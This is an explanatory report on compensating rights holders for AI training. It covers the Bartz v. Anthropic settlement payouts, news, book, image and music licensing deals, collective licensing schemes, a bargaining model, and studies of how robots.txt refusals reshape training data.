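Anthropic gave the authors' lawyers its 7 million files during the lawsuit, and the lawyers used them to draw up the list of eligible works, according to Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Search Tips for Works List Lookup*. No author could have compiled that list without those files. *The Atlantic* had published a searchable version of LibGen, but it showed what the collection contained in 2025, not what Anthropic had downloaded in 2021 and 2022.

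The Romance Studio's *Anthropic Settlement Portal Goes Live* breaks down the total number of files. Roughly 3 million were duplicates, and another 2.5 million were works in languages other than English, most without American registration. Many of the remaining 1.5 million English-language works were unregistered or registered too late. The final list contained 482,460 works, about 12% of the files left after removing duplicates.

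Each work on the list received an equal award of about $3,000 before costs, regardless of its sales. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces the novelist Courtney Milan's calculation of $3,127 per claimed work after costs, made after the judge reduced the lawyers' fees to about $101.5 million. A writer's share of this depends on contracts and old paperwork.

| Rights holder | Share of the award |
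|---|---|
| Self-published author who registered in time | All of it |
| Author with a current publisher that registered in time | Half by default; the publisher gets the other half |
| Author whose publisher failed to register | None; possibly a claim against the publisher for breach of contract |
| Contributor to an anthology | Probably none, because the publisher's registration usually covers only the collection as a whole |
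| Translator on a flat fee | None |
| Foreign publisher without American registration | None |

The positions of translators and anthology contributors come from the guild's separate Q&A, *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025). Many writers had left registration to their publishers and learned only from the settlement that their works were unregistered. Macmillan accepted responsibility and promised to pay its authors what they had lost. Writer Beware knew of no other publisher that had done the same by April 2026 (*Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, 2026). Publishers with better registration records did well. Bloomsbury had 14,087 titles on the settlement's list, which could bring it about $21 million.

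Several Italian publishers and others asked the court to add their books. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, refused because people outside the class have no standing to object to its settlement. She also rejected requests for a licensing scheme and for the deletion of AI models. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, but it told the court that it had not used either collection to train any model it released commercially. The settlement covers only past conduct and does not release claims about what Anthropic's models produce.

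The judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Three law firms appealed over fees, and a class member filed a late notice of appeal, partly over the exclusion of unregistered books. According to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026), both sides agreed in September that the settlement was in effect, provided that the courts did not let a late appeal proceed. The first payments were scheduled for the week of 23 November, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reported that week that the money had started to arrive.

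The first instalment was $2,203.56 per work, about 70% of the award. Payment is delayed for works whose claimants disagree about the split. Anthropic had until September 2027 to pay the last $450 million, but its stock market flotation on 19 November made the money due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026).

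### Do class actions solve the problem of cost?

A class action spares individuals the cost of suing. In *Bartz*, the lawyers had worked more than 22,000 hours by December 2025 and expected to work nearly 12,000 more. Class members paid nothing in advance. Fees and expenses came out of the fund and amounted to about $278 per claimed work.

The settlement administrator also searched for the owners, combining contact details from the Authors Guild, more than 170 publishers, the Copyright Office, Amazon and other sources. It sent notices that reached potential owners of 99.5% of the works. By 16 April 2026, people had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list. Participation in class actions is typically below 10%, according to Writer Beware. The class action supplied the knowledge, monitoring and money needed for enforcement, so an author who had never heard of LibGen could receive a letter,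 fill in a form and get paid.

It still worked best for people whom the administrator could reach in a language they understood. The novelist Laura Esquivel, who lives in Mexico and speaks Spanish, told the court that she could not understand the notice and that nobody had provided a translation. She learned about the settlement from a friend on 10 February 2026, the day after the opt-out deadline. The judge accepted her late request, partly because she had had a stroke. Esquivel has since joined a group of lawsuits by about 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement to seek more than $3,000 per work.

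The class action could not make up for missing registrations. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) points out that owners outside the class can still bring their own cases. But without timely registration they can't claim statutory damages, so they would have to prove what they lost or what the company gained from their book. The lawyers in *Bartz* charged between $550 and $2,250 an hour, so a sum equal to the settlement's award per book would pay for less than six hours of work even at the lowest rate.

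Illustrators whose drawings a crawler took from the web would find it harder to form a similar class. Drawings posted online have no ISBN, and probably few appear in the Copyright Office's records. The illustrators would also have to answer the fair use defence that Alsup accepted for training. The owners of the pirated books avoided that defence by suing over how Anthropic obtained its copies.

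## Who gets licensing deals, and on what terms?

Some rights holders would rather sell permission than refuse it. The most direct way is to license their work to a single developer, in a contract that sets what the developer may copy, how it may use the copies and what it pays. Rob Kelly, who writes the newsletter Media & the Machine, had logged 99 such deals by September 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). For comparison, Lawenda's crawl covered more than 3.4 million websites in five countries.

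### What news groups earn

The best-known prices come from two American news companies.

| Seller | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | $250 million over five years |
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year for three years |
| The New York Times | Google | $100 million |
| The New York Times | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year |

The OpenAI and Google figures come from Kelly, and the Amazon price comes from Columbia Journalism Review. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) cites The Wall Street Journal for the Meta price. If Meta pays the maximum, News Corp earns about $100 million a year from OpenAI and Meta together. Nearly all of that is profit because the articles already exist. Kelly thinks the OpenAI money alone could exceed what most of News Corp's publications earn.

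Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, says in AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026) that News Corp's deal with OpenAI is good business for News Corp but an exception that the rest of the industry has mistaken for a baseline.

Many other prices are secret. Davies reports that Condé Nast's then chief executive disclosed a multi-year deal with Meta at an internal meeting, but not what it pays. People Inc., a magazine publisher, had $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors.

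Estimates of the whole market are also unreliable. Quartz (2026) quotes one research firm that valued the worldwide market for AI training datasets at $3.59 billion in 2025, and another that valued dataset licensing alone at $4.8 billion. Licensing is only part of the market, so either at least one figure is wrong or the firms are measuring different things.

Few companies are buying licences. OpenAI had announced 24 deals by June 2026, almost double the number for Microsoft or Meta, according to Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026). An interviewee told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest, while Google signs a handful more. A country's second-largest newspaper group may therefore have little chance of a deal with OpenAI.

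Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) describes local newspapers, indigenous media, publishers in languages other than English and individual creators as "effectively absent" from the market. The article draws on a report from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power. Kelly, who comes from the business side, also sees a gap among mid-sized publishers. He says large publishers have lawyers and small ones mostly want AI tools to mention them, while those in between have neither the lawyers nor much to gain from a mention.

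### Paying for answers instead of training

Not all licensing deals include consent to training. In 2024 the vast majority of announced deals covered training, but Kelly now finds that it is the main emphasis in only 40% to 50% of deals. The rest of the money is moving to retrieval.

Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, blames the courts' slowness, because few companies want to build a system for buying training data when a judge may soon rule that they can use it without paying. The US Department of Justice has told the court in The New York Times's case against OpenAI that training is fair use. But it conceded that an answer that reconstructs and spreads an original work may not qualify as transformative, which is usually one requirement of a fair use defence.

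The AI deals Google announced with publishers in December 2025 did not mention licensing (Tobitt, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, 2026). But by June 2026 Google wanted broader permissions to train models on publishers' content, according to MediaPost's *Google Eyes Broader Publisher Licensing* (2026).

The Brookings article objects to separating training from retrieval. A chatbot can summarise this morning's news only because its model learned to write from earlier articles, so a price for retrieval alone leaves publishers unpaid for training. This fairly describes where the value comes from, but a seller can charge only for what it can withhold, and American publishers don't yet know whether they can stop AI companies from training on their articles.

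AI companies probably pay some of the licensing money to avoid or end lawsuits. Direct deals tend to go to well-known publishers that could afford to sue, and the Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing one. The New York Times licenses its work to Amazon while suing OpenAI. An illustrator whom nobody expects to sue can't use the threat of a lawsuit to negotiate a deal.

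Most contracts combine a fixed payment with one that depends on use, according to Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*. Exceptions include People Inc.'s contract with Meta, which the publisher describes as "all-you-can-eat", and an Amazon contract that pays Reach, which owns the Mirror and Express newspapers in Britain, according to use.

Sellers also receive benefits other than licence fees. Digiday reported that in January 2025 OpenAI gave the news site Axios funding for four local newsrooms, technology, and links in ChatGPT's answers. The business directory Yelp got a button in ChatGPT that lets people request a quote from a plumber, which could be worth more to Yelp than a fee.

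Links from AI tools have turned out to be weak compensation for publishers that sign licensing deals. Publishers with deals at first received many more clicks from these tools than publishers without them. According to the Brookings article, that advantage had almost disappeared by the end of 2025, and click-through rates from AI systems had fallen to about a sixth of their earlier level.

### Books, journals, pictures and music

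Licence prices for books are easier to compare because publishers can quote them per title. In 2024 HarperCollins, owned by News Corp, offered an AI company a three-year licence to selected non-fiction books for $5,000 each.

Academic publishers license their works in bulk. In 2024, Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, announced an initial fee of $10 million from Microsoft. Wiley reported about $40 million of AI licensing revenue for its 2025 financial year. *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)* lists a single Wiley contract with Amazon at $100 million to $150 million. That figure looks doubtful because it is more than double what Wiley reported from all its AI customers combined, although the contract came later.

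Stock agencies license pictures to AI companies in bulk, at low prices per picture. Reuters reported in April 2024 that Shutterstock had signed contracts worth $25 million to $50 million each with large technology companies, and that Freepik, a smaller agency, had licensed most of its 200 million images for two to four cents each. Getty Images is a minority investor in Bria, a company that trains image models on licensed pictures, and was one of the suppliers that sold it those pictures, according to Digiday.

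In music, the record companies sued before they agreed to license. Universal settled with the music generator Udio in October 2025 and agreed to license a new service. Warner followed in November with a deal that *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (Wolff, Sholder and Safran, 2026) describes as a similar opt-in arrangement. Neither Universal nor Warner published a price. Three record companies control most of the world's commercial recordings, so a developer can license a lot of music through a few deals, which would not be possible for illustration.

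### What reaches the authors

Whether a deal includes the author's consent depends mostly on an older contract, often one signed before anybody was selling books to AI companies.

HarperCollins asked authors for permission to license their books for AI training. J.S. Held's *AI Content Licensing Deals for Textual Works* lists this request among the sources for its survey of deals. Authors who agreed received $2,500 per title, half the fee, and books by those who declined were left out. The Authors Guild welcomed the choice but thought half was too much for the publisher to keep. The $2,500 is in the same range as the award per book in the *Bartz* settlement, which compensated owners for piracy rather than paying for permission.

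Taylor & Francis did not ask its authors for permission before licensing their work to Microsoft. Many had signed over their copyright or granted broad licences, and some learned of the deal from the news. The publisher said it would pay royalties where contracts provided for them, but journals rarely pay royalties, so journal authors usually get nothing. Cambridge University Press, by contrast, wrote to its authors for permission, which suggests that a publisher with thousands of authors can ask them if it has their contact details.

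In the United States, a newspaper normally owns what its staff write, so it can license their articles without consulting them or sharing the income. Freelances' rights depend on their contracts. French law, by contrast, entitles journalists to a share of what their employers earn from the press publishers' right. Le Monde, which has sold content to OpenAI and Meta, has an agreement with its unions that gives journalists a quarter of such income.

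Warner's deal with Udio lets artists choose whether to opt in, but they can't judge the offer very well without information such as the price.

Wikipedia's volunteers publish under an open licence that already allows reuse. *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity* reports that the five companies bought faster access in larger volumes than they could get by scraping. The foundation sells a service, so it doesn't need to own the articles. This model might suit the community archive, which could charge for clean scans and transcripts of material whose copyright it does not hold. But the buyer would still need a legal basis for training on the letters, and a cautious buyer might decline. Reddit sells its users' posts without giving them a vote or a share of the money.

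### When a deal costs more than the works

Arranging a licence takes lawyers, meetings, ownership checks and file transfers, and much of that work is the same for a small catalogue as for a large one. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that each work is worth $5 to a developer and that a deal costs $20,000 to arrange, counting both sides. The works must then be worth more than the arrangements:

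number of works × $5 > $20,000

A seller therefore needs more than 4,000 works. The illustrator has 300, worth $1,500, so the deal would lose $18,500 even if both sides wanted it and she charged nothing.

The price per work matters as much as the number of works. Five books would cover the same costs at HarperCollins's $5,000 per title, but it would take more than half a million pictures at Freepik's four cents each. The illustrator's portfolio would be worth $12 at that rate.

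Lowering the cost of a deal helps much more than persuasion. If a standard contract cut that cost to $1,000, the threshold at $5 per work would fall to 200 works, and the illustrator would meet it. The News/Media Alliance, an American publishers' association, offers its members a template for this reason. Its president, Danielle Coffey, told Digiday that the template saves both sides many meetings. Under the alliance's deal with Bria, publishers get paid according to how often their content contributes to AI responses.

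Sellers can also share one deal. If 1,000 illustrators with 300 drawings each split the $20,000 cost, each pays $20. At four cents per picture, each would earn only $12, and the group would still have to enrol every member and check who owns what. An intermediary that wants to serve illustrators like these has to be able to add each extra member at almost no cost.

### Pay-per-crawl and marketplaces

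Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl, launched in mid-2025, lets a site owner set one price per request instead of negotiating a deal. When a participating crawler requests a page, the server responds with status code 402, "Payment Required", and the price. The crawler can repeat the request with an agreement to pay, and Cloudflare then delivers the page, collects the money and passes it to the site owner. A crawler can also state in its first request the most it will pay.

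Arranging a sale costs almost nothing, but the income may also be close to zero. If the illustrator had her own site and charged one cent per page, the operator of a training crawler that fetched all 300 drawings once would owe her $3. Crawlers that retrieve pages to answer users' questions return more often, which is another reason the system suits news better than drawings.

It also has the weakness of every location-based mechanism, because it gives control to whoever runs the site rather than to the rights holder. The illustrator can't set a price for her work on a social network, but the fan who reposted her fox could set one on his blog and keep the money. A developer that doesn't want to pay can look for a free copy.

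Marketplaces gather many sellers' content and let developers pay for what they use. The Associated Press joined Microsoft's marketplace in 2025, according to Digiday's *Associated Press deal cements Microsoft’s quiet rise in AI licensing*. According to the Brookings article, there are more than a dozen intermediaries, including TollBit, ScalePost, ProRata and Created by Humans. They offer combinations of bot blocking, pay-per-use sales and attribution (estimating how much each source contributed to an answer and dividing revenue accordingly). The article gives no prices or payouts for them. Kelly told The Media Copilot that, as far as he knew, ProRata's publishers had not yet received any money.

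Sellers on these marketplaces compete with scrapers who resell the same pages without permission. Pachal cites an estimate of about $1 billion for the business of scraping the web and selling the results to AI companies, advertising agencies and investors. That is good evidence of demand for web content, but the competition from scrapers makes it harder to sell that content with permission.

The Brookings article also warns that most of the start-ups depend on venture capital, so a large technology company could buy them. Google's and Microsoft's AI products already reduce publishers' traffic, while publishers increasingly depend on the two companies for licensing income. According to the article, independent advertising technology went through something similar before Google came to dominate it.

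### Really Simple Licensing and its collective

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) combines a file format with an organisation that negotiates. Doug Leeds, a former chief executive of Ask.com, and Eckart Walther, who helped create the RSS format for news feeds, launched both in September 2025. A site owner who uses the format adds a line like this to robots.txt:

```
License: https://example.com/license.xml
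```

The line points to a second file that lists which uses the owner permits and at what price. Payment options include a charge per crawl and a charge per inference, meaning each time a model uses the work to produce an answer, according to Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard*. The format is free. It sets out the owner's terms but cannot make a crawler pay, so the founders have also recruited companies that can block crawlers. Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly have agreed to use the standard to check crawlers, as RSL's John Boyden explained in Veseling (2026), *RSL’s AI-use compensation plan for news*.

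The negotiating arm, a non-profit, aims to reduce the cost of making deals. Boyden argues that a developer doesn't need 100,000 separate contracts if it can sign one with the collective. Members pay no fee, can leave after a month, and may sell the same content elsewhere. The collective will keep a percentage of the royalties to cover its costs, as ASCAP does when it licenses music for American songwriters.

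Publishers signed up quickly, but money came more slowly. The RSL Collective (2025) announced that more than 1,500 organisations had endorsed the standard by December 2025. The founders were still working out the royalty rules in late 2025, and in April 2026 Boyden said that compensation for the vast majority of publishers was "effectively zero".

In November 2026, the collective renamed itself the Internet Licensing Collective and announced a deal with Yahoo, its first customer. The collective includes more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms, according to the launch statement quoted in Schwartz (2026), *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage*. Yahoo pays a single fee for access to the collective's content, and the fee rises with revenue. Leeds declined to disclose the amount in an interview for Guaglione (2026), *Yahoo becomes first licensee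 of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*.

The RSL Collective's first licence is real progress for small publishers but a modest test of collective licensing, because the buyer, Yahoo, was among the first supporters of RSL, as the collective's *New RSL Web Standard and Collective Rights Organization Automate Content Licensing* (2025) shows. The licence also covers Scout, Yahoo's AI search engine, where Yahoo pays for content used in answers. None of the largest model developers has bought a training licence through the collective.

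Leeds compares the system to Spotify, and Digiday reported in 2025 that the collective was likely to pay members a share of revenue, with minimum thresholds. Spotify pays no recording royalties on a track with fewer than 1,000 streams in a year. A similar rule would keep the collective's administrative costs low, but the smallest members, such as the illustrator, could get nothing.

The sums under discussion are much larger than those paid. Mather Economics, an analytics firm, estimated on the day of the Yahoo announcement that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. It based this estimate on OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue and a model of how AI improves with more training data. Such a model can estimate the combined value of all the content, but sellers may not be able to get that price.

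### One work among a billion

Cheap contracts would give the illustrator little bargaining power, because a developer can replace her drawings with other people's. Pachal cites the media analyst Brian Morrissey's example that an AI needs only one enchilada recipe, however good yours is.

A simple model makes the point more exactly. Suppose that a collection of *n* interchangeable works is worth

V = a ln n

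to a developer, where *a* is a constant amount of money and ln is the natural logarithm. Under this formula each tenfold increase in the collection adds the same value, about 2.3*a*, whether the developer goes from a thousand works to ten thousand or from a hundred million to a billion. The formula is an assumption chosen for its simplicity. Researchers who measure how models improve with data usually fit different curves, but those flatten out too.

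If a collection of *n* works is worth *a* × ln(*n*) to a developer, one more work adds about *a*/*n*. Suppose the collection has a billion works, each with a different owner, and the developer pays each owner exactly what it would lose by leaving out that one work. Each owner receives about a billionth of *a*, so the total payment is about *a*. The collection is worth *a* × ln(1,000,000,000), or about 20.7*a*, so the owners together receive about 5% of its value. The developer keeps the rest, although it would have nothing without the works.

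This also shows that the $5 in the earlier example was generous. For one work among a billion to add $5, *a* would have to be $5 billion, and the whole collection would have to be worth about $104 billion to a single developer.

Owners can do better by bargaining together. If a coalition controls a share *s* of the works and withholds them all, the developer loses −a ln(1−s).

| Share of works in the coalition | Paid if members sell separately | Value the coalition can withhold | Withheld value as a share of the total |
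|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10a | 0.11a | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.50a | 0.69a | 3.3% |
| 90% | 0.90a | 2.30a | 11.1% |
| 99% | 0.99a | 4.61a | 22.2% |

The value of joining a coalition depends on nearly all other rights holders joining too. A small coalition gains almost nothing, because the developer is hardly affected by losing a tenth of its data. A coalition with half the data can withhold about 40% more value than its members would earn separately. With 90% of the data, it can withhold more than two and a half times what they would earn separately.

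Members of a large coalition also have an incentive to leave. If 90% of the works are off the market, only 100 million remain, and one more work is worth ten times as much as before. A publisher could get a good deal by selling while the others hold out. The Internet Licensing Collective allows this because its terms are non-exclusive. Those terms help it recruit, but they weaken any threat to withhold content, since the developer can go directly to the collective's most valuable members.

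Withholding is effective only if the developer has no other way to get the works, and developers may already have copies or a legal exception that lets them make more. The example of the 90% coalition therefore gives an upper limit on what its members could demand, and most real coalitions would get less.

The model does not hold when works are not interchangeable. Suppose the community archive holds 600 of the 1,000 documents that exist online in its language. By the same formula, it could withhold about 13% of the value of that smaller collection, compared with 4% for a coalition holding 60% of a billion works. Nobody would need to organise a coalition either, because one archive already holds the documents. But scarcity gives the archive bargaining power only with a developer that wants the language, and *a* may be tiny for a language with few speakers because few customers will pay for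 a model that handles it well.

The Associated Press offers something both scarce and in demand, because it counts votes in American elections itself, which very few organisations do. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had long relied on fair use instead of paying news publishers, but made its first paid deal with one, the Associated Press, around election day in November 2026. The newspaper group's exclusive stories give it a little of the same advantage for as long as they stay exclusive.

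### A young market

Small sellers may be missing only because the market is new. Kelly counted no deals in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 28 in 2024, and projected 36 for 2026 after a dip in 2025. Music royalties and stock photography also took time to organise, and the tools for selling small catalogues are barely a year old.

Companies building private AI systems for their own staff are a new kind of buyer, and they want reliable specialist material. Digiday says this demand and the rise of smaller language models offer hope to publishers that the large developers ignore. A trade magazine about shipping insurance could well benefit, but it is harder to see who would need a particular set of 300 drawings.

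Publishers are also organising before prices become fixed. Tobitt (2026) reported in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* that the newspaper has joined SPUR, the coalition whose technical lead criticised the October opt-out token. SPUR wants common standards for licensing, which would make deals cheaper for publishers that never joined, provided that the large members don't write them to suit their own needs.

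But the number of deals is a poor measure of how many sellers have found a buyer. The Associated Press alone has signed with Google, Microsoft and Anthropic since January 2025, and News Corp has sold to both OpenAI and Meta. Much of the growth so far comes from more companies buying from the same few sellers. Payments to publishers that had never sold to an AI company would be a better sign that the market is widening, and the Yahoo deal may soon produce some.

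Licensing can also shut out small buyers. A start-up or a university can't pay $50 million a year for one publisher's articles. ProMarket's *Content licensing agreements will concentrate markets without standardized access* (2025) argues that only a few large AI companies can probably afford high-quality data, so private deals could protect them from competition. Macpherson and Tumadóttir fear that exclusive contracts could have the same effect. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) concludes that individual licensing leaves out small developers as well as small rights holders, however well the market works. The think tank consulted two AI developers, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, on its paper, and both would benefit from cheaper access.

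Transaction costs burden start-ups more than large companies. A start-up that needs works from 1,000 sellers would spend $20 million arranging the deals before it paid for any works, and a company with OpenAI's income would spend the same. A collective licence removes most of that cost, and a fee that rises with revenue, like Yahoo's, lets a newcomer pay less while its revenue is low. Leeds says he designed it partly for such entrants.

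## Whose content stays in the training data when refusals are uneven?

Owners with money and technical staff refuse AI training more often than other people. If developers respect those refusals, a growing share of the remaining text comes from people who cannot refuse, have never thought about it or want AI companies to copy their work. Licences partly reverse this shift, because they return some of the largest refusers' work to the companies that pay. The mix of content therefore varies between developers, and it also depends on how much of the lost material other websites repeat.

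### Large sources and the long tail

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) traced C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public collections of training text drawn from Common Crawl, back to the websites that supplied them. The study covered the 2,000 sites that contributed the most tokens to each collection, and a random sample of 10,000 sites that appear in all three. It examined monthly archived copies of the sites' robots.txt files and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

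By the end of that period, 26.5% of the top 2,000 sites had restrictive robots.txt rules, compared with 3.4% of the random sample. Half of the top sites were newspapers or periodicals, and a quarter had a paywall. In the random sample, 71% of sites belonged to organisations or individuals, and fewer than 2% had a paywall. Refusals were thus concentrated among sites that earn money from what they publish.

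Refusing sites supplied 5% to 7% of all the text in the three collections, up from about 1% in mid-2023. Among the largest sources, the share was 20% to 33%, and for the news sites among them it was nearly 45%. Longpre and colleagues expected crawls that respect robots.txt to shift away from news, forums and social media and towards shops and organisations' websites.

Some sites stayed in the training data because they blocked the wrong crawler names. About 4.5% barred "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic told the researchers were not its own, but did not bar its crawler, ClaudeBot. Many more sites objected only in their terms of service, which most crawlers never read. Sites whose terms restricted crawling supplied about 45% of the text in the C4 dataset.

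Large sites were still more likely than small ones to block AI crawlers in 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the million most visited websites and found that 25.2% of the top thousand barred GPTBot, compared with 10.6% of the whole million. Only 4.0% of shopping sites did. Lawenda found a similar gap between more and less popular sites in all five countries he studied.

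### Reliable news and misinformation

The effect of uneven refusals depends on how the sites that refuse differ from the rest. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) studied 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, drawn from the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, whose staff grade news outlets for accuracy and political leaning. They searched each site's robots.txt file for 63 names linked to AI. Among sites that had the file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites.

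The gap opened quickly. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23% of the reputable sites refused at least one AI crawler, and by January 2024 half did. Refusals of GPTBot then levelled off at a little over 52%. Most of the later growth came from publishers adding more crawlers to their robots.txt files. The share of reputable sites barring ClaudeBot, for example, rose from 6.5% in May 2024 to 42.2% a year later.

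Misinformation sites were 493 of the 3,672 sites with a robots.txt file, or 13%. In May 2025, 52.5% of the reputable sites and 4.8% of the misinformation sites barred GPTBot. If a developer dropped every site that did so, about 1,509 reputable sites and 469 misinformation sites would remain, and the misinformation share would rise to 24%. This calculation treats all sites as equally large, and nobody trains on these sites alone. But whatever the starting mix, refusals at these rates double the ratio of misinformation sites to reputable ones.

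The researchers suggest that operators of misinformation sites may lack the awareness, the technical skill or the wish to refuse AI crawlers. A lack of awareness or skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because ten of the fourteen reachable misinformation sites among the world's 10,000 most popular sites placed no limit on AI crawlers in robots.txt. Someone who publishes a false story to spread it has good reason to let a chatbot's developer copy it.

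Misinformation sites may be less open to crawlers than their robots.txt files suggest, because some block crawlers at the server. When the team requested each home page under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites blocked the request. Under another name associated with Anthropic, 18.0% of the reputable sites and 10.2% of the misinformation sites did. Of the 56 misinformation sites that blocked both names, only one also refused both in its robots.txt file. Hosting or security companies may have set up many of the server blocks without the owners' involvement.

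### The political centre refuses most

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sorted news outlets by political leaning, using the same Media Bias/Fact Check ratings. They also sorted a wider group of about 15,000 websites by audience, using earlier research that had matched half a million Twitter accounts to American voter registrations and recorded which sites Democrats and Republicans shared.

| Basis for sorting | Group | Share that bars GPTBot |
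|---|---|---|
| Rated leaning of 3,668 news outlets | Neutral | 58.0% |
| | Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| | Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| Rated accuracy of the same outlets | High | 55.4% |
| | Mixed | 8.4% |
| | Low | 3.7% |
| Audience of about 15,000 websites | Balanced | 18.5% |
| | Strongly Democratic | 7.3% |
| | Strongly Republican | 7.0% |

The large difference in refusals between sites rated left and right disappears when the sites are sorted by audience instead, so it isn't safe to conclude that refusals tilt training data to the right. The difference between the centre and the edges appears with both methods, and it is recent. In September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, sites with balanced and one-sided audiences barred Common Crawl's crawler about equally often, at 2.6% and 3.0%.

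The two studies of news sites rely on the same ratings, so they do not independently confirm each other. Those ratings involve human judgement and mostly cover English-language outlets.

### Refusals by country

For the Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers?*, Richard Fletcher checked the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries. At the end of 2023, 48% of them were blocking OpenAI, ranging from 79% in the United States to 20% in Mexico and Poland. The country samples are small. The American figure represents 11 of the 14 sites with data, and the Mexican and Polish figures represent three sites each.

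Publishers in richer countries were generally more likely to block AI crawlers. Fletcher found no sign that any leading site in Mexico or Poland had blocked Google's AI crawler. Among print titles, 57% blocked OpenAI, compared with 31% of outlets that began online.

Refusal has since become normal among the largest publishers. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* found that only eight of 50 sites allowed Anthropic's training crawler and nine allowed Common Crawl's. But 32 of the 50 let Perplexity fetch pages to answer a user's question, so many of these publishers' articles can reach chatbot users through retrieval even if a developer leaves them out of training.

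### What licences put back

Licensing deals are visible in some robots.txt files. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Wall Street Journal, The Times, Bild, The Washington Post and Le Monde allowed OpenAI's crawlers while explicitly refusing other AI companies' crawlers. Liu and colleagues found that Vox Media's own website and several of its sports sites were among the sites that had begun to allow GPTBot by name in late 2024, after Vox Media signed a deal with OpenAI.

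OpenAI, the best-known developer, lost more text to refusals than its competitors did. In April 2024, the sites that refused it supplied 25.9% of the text from C4's largest sources, according to Longpre and colleagues, while those that refused Meta supplied 4.1%. OpenAI then paid for access to some of the text it had lost.

When a newspaper that has refused crawling licenses its articles to OpenAI, the deal does not restore them to Common Crawl's archives. Universities, start-ups and public projects that build on those archives still lose the newspaper, and they cannot afford a deal of their own. A rich developer can recover some of the refused content through licences, but a local paper that refuses and never gets an offer stays out of everyone's data, at least in principle.

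### Has the public data changed?

If refusals skew training data, the skew should be visible in public datasets built from successive crawls. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined FineWeb, a cleaned collection of English text from Common Crawl. Sites with strongly one-sided audiences supplied 27.7% of the text in the 2020 data and 31.0% in 2025. These are presumably shares of the text from sites with a known audience, although the paper is not explicit about this. Outlets rated highly for accuracy supplied 0.46% of the text in 2020 and 0.26% in 2025.

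The shift is modest, and the researchers do not claim that refusals caused it. Publishers may have changed how much they write, and Common Crawl may have changed which pages it visits.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took samples from each year and ran them through a program trained for FineWeb to score how educational a text is. Of the text since 2022, 9.7% scored high enough to count as educational, up from an average of 8.3% before. Refusals had not made the text worse by this measure, at least in English. But text scores highly for resembling teaching material, and such text can still be false or one-sided.

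Copies made before sites refused have probably reduced the effect of refusals so far. More than 20% of the educational text that Common Crawl collected before 2024 came from sites that now bar its crawler from those pages. A developer that applies a refusal only from the date it was made keeps all of that text. The text will get older each year, while the developer's data from other sites stays current.

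### Training with and without the refusers

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained models that differed only in their data to test what a model loses when sites bar AI crawlers, which counting websites does not measure. They started with FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, and removed every document whose site barred AI crawlers in January 2025, even if the site had allowed them when Common Crawl collected the page. This removed 8% of the tokens, mainly from news, science and technology, and medical sites. The share of personal blogs in the remaining data rose slightly.

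The team trained one model on all the data and another without the refusing sites. For a third model, they also removed 1,158 news publishers to simulate the whole industry opting out, which cut the data by roughly another 4%. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Test | All sites | Without refusing sites | Without news publishers too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten general tests | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
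| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| Questions about events in New York Times articles | 28.9 | 27.5 | 27.3 |

Leaving out the refusing sites barely changed the models' general knowledge. Removing all the news publishers made no difference even on questions about recent changes to facts and about American political claims. The models without refusing sites did get worse at facts that usually appear in tables, lists or databases, and at spotting statements deliberately altered to mislead. They also did slightly worse on questions about what The New York Times had reported, and reproduced a little less of its text word for word.

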